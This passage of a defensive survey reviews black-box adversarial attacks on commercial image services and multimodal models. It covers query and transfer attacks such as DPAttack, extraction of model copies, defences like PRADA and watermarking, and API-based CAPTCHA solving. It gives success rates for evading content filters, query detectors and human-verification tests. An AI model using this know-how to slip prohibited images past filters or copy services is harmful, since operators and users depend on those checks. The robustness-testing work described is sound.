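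An earlier version of the work, *Query-efficient Black-box Adversarial Examples* (Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017), includes an untargeted attack on the same service. Google had labelled a photograph of a rifle with terms such as "weapon" and "firearm". Lowering the score of one label would have left the others in place, so the team lowered the highest score among all the labels that meant something like "gun". This is a good definition of success for a service that returns many true labels at once, and later studies haven't always been as strict.

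Until 2023, researchers who attacked commercial systems with label-only searches typically tested three to five images because each image took so many paid queries. Debenedetti and colleagues used the RayS attack, which was cheap enough for them to test 200 images on a commercial adult-content detector.

### Attacks with 10 to 20 queries

*Low-Cost Hard-Label Adversarial Attack with Theoretical Foundations* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested a new label-only attack, DPAttack, on image-labelling services from Imagga, Google, Tencent and Baidu. DPAttack builds on RayS and ADBA, which begin by changing every pixel the same way, but it starts from a better direction. It measures how much coarse and fine detail the image contains and generates a blocky pattern with a similar mix, without using any queries. It then flips whole patches of that pattern, where RayS would cut across them.

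The table gives success rates for ADBA and for the version of DPAttack that sets the block size automatically, with the median number of queries in brackets. Both attacks were untargeted. The L∞ limits of 0.05 and 0.1 correspond to about 13 and 26 brightness steps.

| Service | ADBA, limit 0.05 | DPAttack, limit 0.05 | ADBA, limit 0.1 | DPAttack, limit 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Imagga | 83% (61) | 100% (23) | 99% (41) | 100% (16) |
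| Google | 53% (26) | 100% (21) | 68% (24) | 100% (15) |
| Tencent | 33% (25) | 75% (23) | 56% (33) | 97% (17) |
| Baidu | 65% (25) | 90% (21) | 80% (24) | 99% (16) |

Liu and colleagues describe this as a cut from tens or hundreds of queries to between 10 and 20. That is fair for Imagga, but on the other three services ADBA's successful attacks already needed few queries. On Tencent at the tighter limit, the medians are nearly the same, at 25 and 23. DPAttack's main advantage there is that it worked on 75 percent of the images, compared with 33 percent for ADBA. A second version of DPAttack with a fixed block size had medians as low as 4, but the team picked the size that had performed best overall, and the counts don't include the queries used to find it.

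At the looser limit, DPAttack hardly has to search. On ResNet-50, its starting direction reached the boundary at a median distance of 0.069, compared with 0.341 for random noise and 0.533 for RayS's starting direction. With a limit of 0.1, the starting direction alone would therefore take most images past the boundary on a similar classifier. The version in the table needed 15 to 17 queries, and it used about 15 of them to choose its block size.

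Part of the 5,000-fold drop in queries, from 100,000 for the first decision-based attack to 20 for DPAttack, comes from accepting larger changes to the image. Boundary Attack's 4,555 queries at a fixed L2 limit are a better baseline, but even that limit is stricter than DPAttack's. DPAttack could change every pixel value of a ResNet-50 input by 0.05, which gives an L2 norm of about 19. The improvement is probably still a factor of a hundred or so, but nobody has run the two attacks on the same API under the same limit.

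I would also hesitate over what counts as a success on these services.

 

The first source of uncertainty is what counts as success when a service returns several labels. Liu and colleagues count an attack as successful when the top label changes, and their settings give no separate rule for these services. In Google's street scene, Street scored only 0.02 higher than the next labels. Taken literally, the rule would count an attack as successful if it lowered Street's score by 0.03, even though every label on the list would still be true. That change would not have counted as a success in the 2017 rifle test.

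The number of images used in the API tests is also a little unclear. The paper generally uses 200 images chosen at random from ImageNet's validation set, and its laboratory tables contain many half-percentages, as one would expect from that number. However, every API success rate is a whole percentage, so the API tests may have used only 100 images.

None of the four services was acting as a content filter. A labeller with thousands of labels has many that are close to a given image, whereas the boundary of a two-class filter may be much farther away. The adult-content test is probably a better guide for filters, though it used an older attack, RayS, which needed 172 flagged queries to reach a median change of 32 brightness steps. For a labelling service, it seems sensible to assume that an attacker can change the top label of most images for a few cents. The attack also needs so few queries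 that a detector has little history to use, and Liu and colleagues report that a noisier version evaded the detector Blacklight.

### Estimating exposure on an internal copy

Published numbers can't replace a test of the operator's own classifier, because attack success varies widely between classifiers. In one of Liu and colleagues' comparisons, DPAttack's success rate ranged from 18.5 to 65 percent across six ImageNet classifiers, with a budget of 50 queries and a limit of 0.05.

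The best place to run the test is an internal copy of the service, with the same model, thresholds, image processing and answer format as the public one. Queries there use only computing time, and the test can't disturb customers. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that probing other companies' APIs may breach those companies' terms of service, and an internal copy also avoids this legal problem.

The main result should be a curve showing the share of all tested images on which the attack succeeds within each query budget. Here are some points from such curves for ResNet-50, again with a limit of 0.05 and 200 images.

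| Query budget | HopSkipJump | RayS | ADBA | DPAttack |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | 6% | 16.5% | 22.5% | 55% |
| 100 | 15% | 25% | 49.5% | 66% |
| 500 | 20.5% | 70.5% | 87.5% | 92% |
| 1,000 | 20.5% | 89.5% | 93.5% | 97.5% |
| 5,000 | 21% | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The second row implies that if an operator limits each account to 100 queries a day, DPAttack would succeed on about two-thirds of images using one account for one day. With a limit of 50, it would still succeed on more than half.

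The median number of queries per successful attack is misleading because it leaves out failures. HopSkipJump failed on 94 percent of the images at a budget of 50, while RayS failed on none at a budget of 5,000. Yet the medians alone make HopSkipJump look like the greater threat, because its successes took a median of 13 queries and RayS's took 263. A better single measure is the budget at which an attack has succeeded on half of all images. That budget is roughly 200 queries for RayS, 100 for ADBA and under 50 for DPAttack, while HopSkipJump never reached half.

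The mean is worth reporting too, since a few images that are hard to attack can account for most of the queries. Ilyas and colleagues reported a mean of 24,780 queries in 2017 and a median of 11,550 in 2018 for what appears to be the same Inception v3 experiment.

It's best to run each attack once per image with the largest budget and record the query at which it first succeeds, so that every point on the curve comes from the same runs. In Liu and colleagues' results, HopSkipJump's success rate falls from 20 percent at 300 queries to 16.5 percent at 400. That can't happen within a single set of runs, so they seem to have tested each budget separately. The sample size also limits how seriously to take differences of a few percentage points.

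HopSkipJump's poor result is also suspicious because the attack did better elsewhere with fewer queries. Debenedetti and colleagues got it to a median change of 8 brightness steps on ResNet-50 with 3,591 queries. Liu and colleagues allowed nearly 13 steps and 5,000 queries, and it still failed on 79 percent of images. They had adjusted it for very small query budgets, which may have ruined its slope estimates at larger ones. A badly tuned attack can make a classifier look safe, so an operator should check that each attack roughly reproduces its published results on a public model before running it on the internal copy.

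The last check is whether the altered image still fools the real service after being saved as a file and uploaded. Many laboratory attacks don't limit the precision of pixel values, but an image file rounds them to whole brightness steps. Debenedetti and colleagues had to make RayS's distance measurements coarser for this reason, and they suspect that rounding explains much of why the commercial detector was harder to fool than their laboratory models.

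The effect of resizing and compression depends on where they happen. If the service shrinks every image before classifying it, the attacker's queries all pass through that step, so the search adapts to it automatically. If the attacker searches on a vendor's API and then uploads the result to a forum that compresses images before classifying them, the search hasn't accounted for the compression, which may undo the attack. Testing on an internal copy that skips these steps will therefore misestimate the attack's success, and the estimate could be too high or too low.

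To test a filter, an operator might take 200 prohibited images and find that the filter already misses 10 of them, which is worth reporting separately. The attack succeeds on 120 of the other 190 within 500 queries. The operator saves those 120 altered images as ordinary files and sends them through the real upload process, including resizing and compression, and 80 still evade the filter. The attack's success rate is 80 out of 190, or 42 percent, compared with 63 percent before the upload process.

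The operator shouldn't treat the missing 21 points as permanent protection, since an attacker can search for images that still fool the classifier after resizing and compression. This search may take many more queries. When Ilyas and colleagues looked for images that kept their wrong label under rotations of up to 30 degrees, they needed an average of 3.78 million queries for each of ten images, about 150 times their usual mean. Mild compression changes an image much less than a 30-degree rotation does, so surviving an upload probably takes far fewer extra queries. The operator can measure how many by rerunning the attack with the resizing and compression inside the loop.

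## Measuring attacks prepared on other models or on a copy

Searches such as RayS and DPAttack use the service's own answers, so the operator can see them happening. In a transfer attack, the attacker instead makes the adversarial example on their own computer, using a surrogate model whose gradient they can compute, and sends only the finished image to the target. A successful attack takes one query, so a detector has no earlier queries to compare it with, and a content filter that lets the image through raises no flag.

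Failed attempts still hurt the attacker if the filter penalizes flags. If each image has a 20 percent chance of getting through, a spammer who needs any one image to succeed will send five on average, and the filter will flag four of them. Someone who needs one particular image to get through can't rely on that average, because altered versions of the same picture tend to fail together.

### Why an image made for one model can fool another

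The two-pixel classifier from the previous section outputs "cat" when 5*a* − 2*b* − 0.5 is above zero, where *a* and *b* are the brightness of the pixels. Suppose the attacker has never queried it but has a surrogate that outputs "cat" when 3*a* − *b* − 0.6 is above zero. Both models classify the image (0.5, 0.5) as a cat. The attacker can see from the surrogate's formula that darkening *a* and brightening *b* lowers its value. Changing each by 0.2 gives (0.3, 0.7), where both formulas equal −0.4, so neither model outputs "cat". The score-based attack needed eight queries to find the same image.

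This attack uses only the signs of the surrogate's weights, which are right even though the weights themselves are wrong. A different surrogate, with the formula 3*a* + *b* − 1.4, also classifies the original image as a cat, but it would lead the attacker to darken both pixels. The resulting image, (0.3, 0.3), fools that surrogate, but the target scores it +0.4 and still classifies it as a cat.

In a large image, an attack can transfer even if the surrogate gets many of the signs of the target's weights wrong. Suppose the weights are all the same size and the surrogate gets 55 percent of their signs right. Inception's input has 268,203 numbers, so the right signs outnumber the wrong ones by about 26,800, and the image moves a tenth as far towards the boundary as it would if the attacker knew every sign. With random noise, the typical imbalance would be only about 500. Real classifiers are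 at best roughly linear over small changes, so this calculation explains why transfer is possible but doesn't predict how often it works.

In *Beyond Deceptive Flatness*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2025) compare transfer to the way a trained model generalises. Optimising an image on the surrogate is like training, and sending it to an unknown target is like testing. An image can overfit by exploiting a quirk of the surrogate that the target lacks. Many attacks therefore look for "flat" regions, where slightly different images fool the surrogate about equally well, because images from these regions may also fool a slightly different model. Some of these attacks judge flatness by how steady the gradient is around the image. This measure can miss sharp changes next to a region that looks flat, which is the "deceptive flatness" of the title. Attackers can also optimise against several surrogates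 at once, so that no single model's quirks dominate.

### Four cloud platforms in 2022

Most early evidence on transfer came from laboratories, where the surrogate and the target often had similar designs and training data. Mao and colleagues tested whether the conclusions held for services from Google, Amazon, Alibaba and Baidu. They used two tasks, recognising objects from ten ImageNet classes and classifying the gender of a face. They combined different surrogates, training methods and nine attack algorithms into 180 settings and applied each to the same 200 starting images, which produced 36,000 adversarial images. They tested Google's service only on the object task because it didn't offer gender classification.

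They first had to decide which labels counted as correct, because the services returned several labels per image and their label lists didn't match the surrogate's ten classes. For each service and class, they looked at the labels returned for unaltered images and picked out the correct ones by hand, accepting "Sports" for a baseball, for example. They then ignored labels that scored below 50 percent on Amazon and Google, or below 10 percent on Alibaba and Baidu, which give many of their labels low scores. An image counted as misclassified only if none of the remaining labels was correct.

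If the hand-made list leaves out an acceptable label, the attack looks more successful than it was, and if it includes one that is too general, the attack looks weaker, because an altered image of a baseball that still gets "Sports" counts as correctly classified. An operator who repeats the test should have someone else check the list before the attack runs.

The team also counted how often the service gave the altered image the same wrong label as the surrogate had. This is a separate measure because a service can return the right and the wrong label together. The table gives average rates, in percent, over all settings with ResNet surrogates, which made up most of the study.

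| Service | Correct object label lost | Surrogate's wrong object label appears | Woman classified as man | Man classified as woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google | 23.2 | 10.0 | – | – |
| Baidu | 19.3 | 2.9 | 6.9 | 11.7 |
| Amazon | 7.1 | 3.8 | 2.8 | 3.6 |
| Alibaba | 6.4 | 9.7 | 8.2 | 4.9 |

These figures describe an attacker who picks a setting at random. An attacker who chooses well can do much better. The team's separate analysis of surrogates from VGG, an older family of classifiers, implies rates of about 45 percent on Google and 29 percent on Amazon for the best VGG model combined with FGSM, an attack that takes a single step along the signs of the gradient. However, the rates include any images that the service would have misclassified without an attack, because the team divided all misclassified images by all images sent. Mao and colleagues also warn against using the table to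 rank the platforms.

Several laboratory conclusions failed on the real services.

| Laboratory conclusion | Result on the four services |
|---|---|
| Targeted attacks almost never transfer | Partly wrong: the surrogate's wrong label appeared for about 3 to 10 percent of images |
| One large gradient step transfers better than many small ones, and attacks that minimise the change do worst | Held |
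| Simpler surrogates transfer better | Failed: a 16-layer VGG beat the 11-, 13- and 19-layer versions by about 8 points |
| VGG surrogates transfer best | Failed: no family of surrogates dominated |
| A looser L∞ limit greatly improves transfer | Partly held: the L2 norm was a much better predictor |
| A larger gap between the top two raw scores improves transfer | Failed: the gap between the top two probabilities was the better guide |

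A more accurate surrogate wasn't reliably better either. Surrogates pretrained on all of ImageNet were about 5 points more accurate, but in the object task, attacks built on them removed the correct label slightly less often and produced the wrong label slightly more often. Similarity to the target is therefore hard to define in a way that predicts transfer. A tester has to try several surrogates and report both the best result and the average.

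One experiment ignored the gradient and moved every pixel value up or down by 0.1 at random, redrawing the pattern up to 1,000 times until it fooled the surrogate. Google misclassified 39.1 percent of these images, Baidu 36.7, Alibaba 25.4 and Amazon 16.5, well above the averages for the designed attacks. A change of 0.1 is about 26 brightness steps, so the noise probably succeeded mostly by damaging the image, with some help from the selection on the surrogate. Any transfer test should include random noise of the same L∞ and L2 norms as a control, because an attack that does no better than this noise has gained nothing from the surrogate.

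### Why two 2019 studies reported nearly 100 percent

Two earlier studies of commercial services reported far higher success rates. *Adversarial Examples Versus Cloud-based Detectors* (Li, Ji and colleagues, 2019) reported about 100 percent against filters for pornography, violence and politicians' faces on five platforms. *Cloud-based Image Classification Service Is Not Robust To Simple Transformations* (Goodman and Wei, 2019) reported about 100 percent with noise on services from Google, Microsoft and Clarifai, and about 50 percent on Amazon's.

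Both studies got these results with ordinary image processing, not a transfer attack from a surrogate, and the changes were easy to see. Li and colleagues added noise, changed the brightness, removed the colour or reduced the picture to black and white dots. For some methods, they increased the strength until the attack worked. On the pornography filters of Google, Amazon and Microsoft, this meant setting as many as a tenth of the pixel values to black or white. In a mid-grey image, the L2 norm per pixel of that much noise is about 1.6 times that of Mao and colleagues' random noise. Baidu's and Alibaba's filters required even more noise.

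Goodman and Wei also blended each photograph with an unrelated background. This succeeded over 98 percent of the time, but the success rate came close to 100 percent only when the original photograph made up 10 to 20 percent of the blend. They report that people could still recognise the cat at 20 percent. An L∞ limit would rule out nearly all of these images, since changing a single pixel from dark to white exceeds any limit used in the laboratory.

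The studies also defined success differently. Goodman and Wei altered 100 pictures of cats and counted a success whenever the top label was not "cat". Microsoft's service had labelled only 58 of the unaltered pictures correctly, so an attack that did nothing would have scored 42 percent. Mao and colleagues' list of acceptable labels would have removed at least some of these false successes.

Li and colleagues used a stricter test. They started only with images that the filter had caught and counted an attack as successful only if the answer flipped completely, so a move from "very likely" to "likely" didn't count. Their 100 percent success rate is therefore a real result, but it means that for each image, some visible distortion defeats the filter. Their Single-Pixel attack, which instead changes more and more individual pixels, succeeded on 8 to 96 percent of images, depending on the filter.

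Visible distortion may be the more relevant test for a forum, because its readers can recognise a grainy picture even when the noise exceeds an L∞ limit. Misreading a photograph buried in noise is a much smaller concern for a company that sells labels. Either operator can report both kinds of attack, as long as it gives each a separate success rate.

### Multimodal models in 2026

A multimodal model has no list of classes, so researchers measure transfer through its descriptions. For example, they take a source photograph of a dog and a target photograph of a clock tower, alter the dog picture slightly, and check whether the model describes it as a clock tower. Researchers once concluded from laboratory studies that targeted attacks like this almost never transfer.

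The surrogates are public vision encoders, networks that turn an image into lists of numbers called features. The best known is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match pictures with their captions. The attacker adjusts the dog picture until the encoders give it nearly the same features as the clock tower picture. Many multimodal models first pass an image through an encoder of this kind, which may be why the attack also works on models whose design is secret.

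The newest results are in *Visual-Invariance-Augmented Feature Optimal Alignment for Transferable Adversarial Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* by Jia, Qin and colleagues (2026), who optimised images on five encoders at once. Their attack matches the features of the whole image to those of a target photograph. It also groups the features of small patches and matches the groups that have a clear counterpart in the target. It varies brightness and colour balance at every iteration so that the result depends less on how any one encoder processes the picture. The L∞ limit was 16 brightness steps.

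In August 2026, five commercial models each received 1,000 altered images. Each model described both the altered image and the target photograph, and GPT-4o scored how similar the two descriptions were. A score of at least 0.5 counted as a success.

| Model | Best earlier attack | New attack |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | 25.0% | 55.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 29.9% | 59.6% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 32.3% | 61.4% |
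| Claude Opus 5 | 68.3% | 75.6% |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | 71.3% | 81.2% |

The new attack averaged 66.7 percent. In 2022, the surrogate's wrong label had appeared for at most a tenth of images on average. The two numbers come from different tasks and definitions, so their ratio means little, but the newer result shows that targeted attacks can transfer to commercial models.

The choice of attack matters as much as the choice of model. Two attacks published in 2025, Chain of Attack and AnyAttack, succeeded on less than 1 percent of images against six slightly older commercial models, while the new attack averaged 75 percent on the same image pairs. An operator who tested only with those two would have concluded that the models were almost immune.

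Three 2026 papers tested attacks on GPT-5.4 with the same limit of 16 steps and the same success threshold, so their results can be roughly checked against one another. In their reruns of M-Attack-V2, an earlier method, the success rates were 37.9, 36.9 and 38.3 percent. The new attack in each paper reached 44.5, 60.8 and 67.2 percent, respectively. The close agreement on M-Attack-V2 suggests that the improvement is real, though two of the papers share an author.

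The 60.8 percent comes from *Adversarial Attacks Against MLLMs via Progressive Resolution Processing and Adaptive Feature Alignment* (Wang, Ma and colleagues, 2026). The attack's success rate fell from 92.5 percent on GPT-4o to 60.8 percent on the later GPT-5.4, but rose from 69.2 percent on Claude 4.6 to 76.5 percent on Claude 4.7. An operator that buys its model from a vendor should therefore repeat the test after an upgrade. The attack took about 109 seconds of computing per image, or about six cents at an assumed $2 an hour for the graphics processor. This is the main cost that the query-based formula leaves out.

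### How the scoring threshold changes the result

A similarity of 0.5 is a fairly generous standard. Under the judge's instructions, descriptions that share a subject but differ in perspective or leave out details score 0.5 to 0.7, and only texts that are nearly identical in meaning score 1.0. *Frequency-Domain Regularized Adversarial Alignment for Transferable Attacks against Closed-Source MLLMs* (Yuan, Mao and colleagues, May 2026) reports results at four thresholds. The table shows the results for the paper's own attack, which was the strongest overall.

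| Model | 0.3 | 0.5 | 0.7 | 0.9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 72.3% | 46.9% | 33.6% | 3.3% |
| GPT-5.4 | 75.4% | 44.5% | 26.8% | 3.8% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 94.2% | 76.8% | 58.5% | 12.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 92.1% | 72.9% | 57.3% | 12.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 50.8% | 32.5% | 4.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 92.9% | 67.4% | 45.5% | 5.2% |

The team also tested three of these models with step-by-step reasoning switched on. Reasoning barely changed the results at 0.5, probably because it starts from features that the attack has already corrupted. At 0.9, Claude Opus 4.6 with reasoning had the highest rate of any commercial model, 15.0 percent.

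The last column is not a reliable measure of the true success rate, because even two accurate descriptions of the same photograph might score below 0.9 if only one mentions the weather. A tester can check this by having the model describe each unaltered target photograph twice and scoring the two descriptions against each other. If those pairs often score 0.85, a threshold of 0.9 will count attacks that worked perfectly as failures. The tester can also score descriptions of the unaltered source photographs against those of the targets to see how often a pair passes by chance.

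To check the results without a similarity score, Yuan and colleagues also extracted up to three key nouns from the description of each target photograph and looked for them in the description of the altered image. On a sample of 100 pairs, GPT-5.4 used at least one of the nouns 73 percent of the time and all of them 20 percent of the time, so the attack often conveys the main subject but seldom the whole scene.

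None of these numbers measures how well an attack evades a content filter. Someone hiding a prohibited image only needs the model to miss the prohibited content, even if it doesn't report a clock tower instead. An attack that turns the description into vague nonsense would fail at every threshold in the table and still get the image published. A filter operator should instead test the model with the production prompt and count how often the answer changes from "prohibited" to "allowed".

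The limit on how much the attack may change the image matters about as much as the threshold. Averaged over three commercial models, Yuan and colleagues' attack succeeded on 4 percent of images with a limit of 4 brightness steps, 28 percent with 8, 60 percent with 16 and 80 percent with 32. Success on GPT-5.4 fell from 43 to 6 percent when the attack used one surrogate instead of three, so a test with a single surrogate can badly understate the risk.

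Image processing has a less predictable effect. On a sample of 100 pairs, Jia and colleagues' attack succeeded 85.5 percent of the time without processing, 80.3 percent after JPEG compression and 60.5 percent after a filter that replaces each pixel with the median of its neighbourhood. The relative drops are more informative than the percentages themselves, because the same attack on the same six models averaged only 75 percent over the full 1,000 pairs. In Yuan and colleagues' tests, JPEG compression made almost no difference, while light blurring reduced success to between 3 and 29 percent, depending on the model. Neither team redesigned its attack to survive the processing, and an attacker who did so might see a smaller drop.

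### Copying a model through its answers

An attacker who can't find a good public surrogate can try to build their own by model extraction. They send images to the service, record its answers and train a model on the pairs. They then compare the copy with the service on new images and choose the next batch from the kinds of images where the copy seems weakest.

A copy's accuracy is easy to confuse with its agreement with the service. Accuracy is how often the copy gives the right answer, and agreement is how often it gives the same answer as the service, right or wrong. If a service is 90 percent accurate and a copy is 85 percent accurate, their agreement can range from 75 percent, when the two never err on the same image, to 95 percent, when the copy repeats all the service's mistakes. Accuracy matters to a competitor who wants to sell a rival service, but an attacker who wants a surrogate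 cares more about agreement, mostly near the boundary between classes.

For very simple models, the attacker can solve equations instead of training a copy, as Tramèr and colleagues did in 2016. The toy classifier has three unknowns, the two weights and the constant, so three queries are enough. Black pixels, (0, 0), score 0.378. The image (1, 0) scores 0.989, and (0, 1) scores 0.076. For each score *s*, the attacker calculates ln(*s*/(1 − *s*)), which undoes the last step of the classifier and gives −0.5, 4.5 and −2.5. The constant is −0.5, the weight of *a* is 4.5 + 0.5 = 5, and the weight of *b* is −2.5 + 0.5 = −2, so the attacker has an exact copy. The digit model on Amazon's service likewise took 650 queries because it had ten classes with 65 unknowns each.

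Li and colleagues considered equation-solving impractical for a commercial model with hundreds of millions of parameters. Even at one query per parameter and $1 per thousand queries, extracting 100 million parameters would cost $100,000, and the equations for a deep network are far harder to solve. In *Cryptanalytic Extraction of Neural Network Models* (2020), Carlini, Jagielski and Mironov recovered an almost exact copy of a network with 100,000 parameters, which is still tiny by commercial standards. This took about 3 million queries, or 30 per parameter.

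Approximate copies take far fewer queries to build. In *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning* (2017), Papernot and colleagues built a "substitute" that only had to be good enough for transfer attacks. They labelled a small set of handwritten digits through the API and trained a first substitute on them. They then shifted each image slightly in the direction that changed the substitute's answer most, sent the shifted images to the API and trained again. After 6,400 queries to the MetaMind service, the substitute was only about 81 percent accurate, yet the service misclassified 84 percent of the adversarial examples made on it. With 800 queries per target, 96 percent of the examples fooled a model hosted by Amazon and 89 percent fooled one hosted by Google. However, digits are an easy case, and the researchers had trained all three targets themselves by uploading data to the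 platforms.

*Knockoff Nets*, published by Orekondy, Schiele and Fritz in 2019, showed that an attacker can copy a classifier without images that resemble its training data. The attacker sends ordinary photographs, even of things the service wasn't built to recognise, and trains a copy on the scores it returns. A classifier of bird species still gives a photograph of a car a score for each species, and these scores reveal something about how it divides up images. With 60,000 queries, the copies reached roughly 80 to 96 percent of the accuracy of the originals on four tasks, from everyday objects to eye disease. At $1 per thousand queries, each copy would cost $60. The team also made what they called a reasonable copy of a commercial image-analysis API for as little as $30.

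*CloudLeak* (Yu et al., 2020) reduced the number of queries further by starting with a publicly available pretrained network. The attack generates adversarial examples on that network, which tend to lie near the boundaries between classes, and sends them to the service as queries. Attacks on services from Microsoft, Face++, IBM, Google and Clarifai used from a few hundred to a few thousand queries. So few queries are enough because the pretrained network can already recognise shapes and textures, and needs the service's answers only to learn the class boundaries for one particular task.

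All of these copies imitated classifiers with few classes. Copying a labeller with more than 10,000 labels, or a multimodal model that answers any question, is a much larger job, and these query counts are a poor guide to how many queries it would take. For attacks on multimodal models, copying may not be worth the trouble, since attackers can already use public encoders as surrogates for a few cents of computing per image.

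An owner can run the copying loop on an internal version of the service and plot the copy's agreement with the service against the number of queries. The owner can then compare the copy with a model trained only on public data. If the public model agrees with the service on 80 percent of images and the copy agrees on 85 percent, access to the service's answers added 5 percentage points of agreement. The owner should also make adversarial examples on both models and test whether those made on the copy fool the service noticeably more often, because that is how the copy would harm customers.

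### Defences against copying

PRADA, which Juuti and colleagues published in 2019, looks for the artificial images that attacks like Papernot's send. For each customer, it measures the distance from every new image to the nearest earlier image that received the same label. For an ordinary customer, these distances roughly follow a bell curve. When an attacker makes images by shifting earlier ones by fixed amounts, the distances bunch together and distort the curve. PRADA raises an alarm when a statistical test finds this distortion. In the original experiments, it caught every attack tested and raised no false alarms.

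To do this, the service has to store information about each customer's past images, which some customers will not want. Frames from a security camera also have unusually regular distances between them, so a customer who sends them could set off the alarm by accident. Before blocking anyone, the owner could ask the customer a question or set a proof-of-work task, which makes the customer's computer do extra calculation.

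PRADA is much less likely to detect an attacker who sends unrelated natural photographs, as in Knockoff Nets, or splits the queries among many accounts. Atli and colleagues studied the first case in *Extraction of Complex DNN Models* (2020). They confirmed the Knockoff Nets results but found that the attack worked less well when the service returned less detailed answers or when the copy had a less suitable design. They also built a detector that flags photographs unlike the service's normal traffic. An attacker with a supply of realistic photographs could still copy the model and evade the known defences.

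A service can also alter its predictions. *Prediction Poisoning*, by Orekondy and colleagues (2020), describes a defense that changes the scores within a set limit so that a model trained on them learns in the wrong direction. The copy made up to 85 times as many errors as it would have with unaltered scores. Customers who need only the top label may not notice the change, but a forum that blocks images scoring above 0.8 would, because an image that should score 0.82 might score 0.77.

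Altering the scores may not stop a transfer attack, as the toy classifier shows. Suppose the service reports 0.939 where the true score is 0.989, and 0.126 where it is 0.076. The attacker's equations now give weights of about 3.2 and −1.4, where the real ones are 5 and −2. The copy is inexact, but both signs are still right, so a transfer attack made on it would produce the same altered image as before. A defence tuned to poison training on a deep network can do more damage, but an attacker may be able to undo some of it. In 2023, Chen and colleagues described an attack called D-DAE, which detects what kind of alteration a service is using and then estimates the original scores. An attacker can also ignore the scores and train on the labels, which the service can't falsify without giving its customers wrong answers.

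Watermarking is meant to help a model's owner prove copying, rather than prevent it. In DAWN, a method by Szyller and colleagues, the service deliberately returns a wrong answer for under half a percent of images, and always gives the same wrong answer for the same image. A copy trained on the answers learns these mistakes. If the owner later suspects that a rival service uses a copy, it can send the rival those images and check whether the same errors appear far more often than chance would explain.

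At a rate of half a percent, a service that handles a million images a day would give up to 5,000 deliberate wrong answers daily. That may be tolerable for sorting holiday photographs but not for screening medical images. An attacker can also remove the watermark while keeping most of the model's accuracy. Lukas and colleagues tested a range of watermarking schemes for image classifiers in a 2022 survey and found that none was robust to such removal in practice. Even a permanent watermark helps only if the owner can query the suspected copy, and an attacker who uses the copy as a private surrogate never has to give anyone access to it.

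## Image tests for humans: how APIs solve them and how to redesign them

Attackers who use an API to solve CAPTCHAs, rather than attacking its classifier, want correct answers. For about ten years, researchers have measured how often these attackers get them.

### From a picture to a submitted answer

A solver is a program that sends the website's picture and instruction, such as "select all squares with motorcycles", to a recognition service or a model. The service or model returns labels, a sentence or coordinates, which the solver turns into clicks and submits. The website replies with a pass or a fail and never reveals the right answer.

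How the solver turns the output into clicks depends on the test. *Robot Visions* (Sivakorn and Gottlieb, 2026) describes two kinds in Google's reCAPTCHA. The nine-picture test shows separate photographs, and the solver can label each one on its own. The sixteen-square test divides one photograph into sixteen squares, so the solver also has to work out which squares the object touches. An object detector can draw a rectangle around a motorcycle, for example, and the solver then selects the squares that the rectangle covers. But a rectangle only roughly matches the object's shape. In one example, it extended below the motorcycle and covered more than half of a square that showed only road, so the answer was wrong.

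If the website requires an exact answer, one wrong square fails the whole test, so solve rates understate how well models recognize individual pictures. Sivakorn and Gottlieb's free local models solved 58 percent of nine-picture tests and 43.5 percent of sixteen-square tests exactly. If errors on different pictures are independent, a model that gets each picture right with probability *q* solves the nine-picture test with probability *q*⁹. A solve rate of 58 percent then means *q* is about 94 percent. The same calculation with *q*¹⁶ gives about 95 percent for the sixteen-square test. This suggests that the solve rate is lower on the larger grid because it has more squares, not because the models are less accurate on each one.

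Most of the research is about reCAPTCHA because most websites with a CAPTCHA use it. *CAPTURE* (Zhang and Zhou, 2025) puts its share at 10.2 million of 11.3 million sites, or about 90 percent.

### Recognition services from 2016 to 2021

Sivakorn and colleagues' 2016 system solved 70.78 percent of 2,235 live reCAPTCHA challenges, taking about 19 seconds on each. Much of this success came from Clarifai's labels. In tests on 700 saved challenges, combining Clarifai with the written hint and Google's reverse image search solved 61 percent, which rose to 67 percent when the team added its program for matching tags to hints. The live system also used 3,000 pictures that the team had labelled by hand, which helped because Google kept reusing pictures.

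reCAPTCHA was also forgiving at the time. It accepted an answer with one wrong picture, and sometimes one with a picture missing. Under exact marking, Clarifai would have solved only 40 percent of the saved challenges. Google removed this tolerance after the researchers reported their findings.

The same system solved 83.5 percent of 200 image tests from Facebook. Facebook's pictures were larger, and its wrong options were unrelated to the right ones, whereas reCAPTCHA might surround a picture of wine with other food and drink. Using wrong options that resemble the right ones is an easy improvement, though it also makes the test harder for people.

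Two years later, in *Towards Evaluating the Security of Real-World Deployed Image CAPTCHAs*, Zhao, Weng and colleagues (2018) compared four image-labelling services and five text-reading services with purpose-trained models and paid human solvers. The table shows the share of selection tests solved. The service column gives the best result from a labelling service, which was Google's in every row except the last, where it was Alibaba's.

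| Test | Best recognition service | Model trained for the test | Best human service |
|---|---|---|---|
| reCAPTCHA, 2015 version | 62% | 88% | 89% |
| reCAPTCHA, 2018 version | 49% | 79% | 95% |
| Facebook | 73% | 86% | 93% |
| China Railway | 16% | 90% | 88% |

The choice of service mattered a lot. On the 2018 version of reCAPTCHA, Microsoft's service solved 8 percent of challenges and Tencent's solved 6 percent. Zhao and colleagues used a standard from earlier research that considers a test broken once a program solves 1 percent of its challenges, so even these services broke it. That threshold is low, but reasonable when failed attempts cost almost nothing.

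Making an image test harder for everyone can stop people more often than it stops a model. China Railway's ticket site used a test with 80 categories of picture and a hint printed in distorted characters. According to a report that Zhao and colleagues cite, 2 percent of people passed on their first attempt, 27 percent on their second and 65 percent on their third. The purpose-trained model passed 90 percent of the time.

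Off-the-shelf labels also need some interpretation. In *Can Today’s Machine Learning Pass Image-Based Turing Tests?*, Zarras, Gerostathopoulos and Méndez Fernández tested six commercial services on 10,500 reCAPTCHA challenges. When the test asked for cars, Amazon's label "automobile", with a suitable confidence threshold, picked 465 car pictures and only 3 others, but it missed 677 pictures that people had marked as cars. A solver that relied on this label alone would find about 41 percent of the cars, and would rarely find all the cars in one challenge. The team therefore learned a combination of words and thresholds for each service and category, and concluded that the services could pass image tests.

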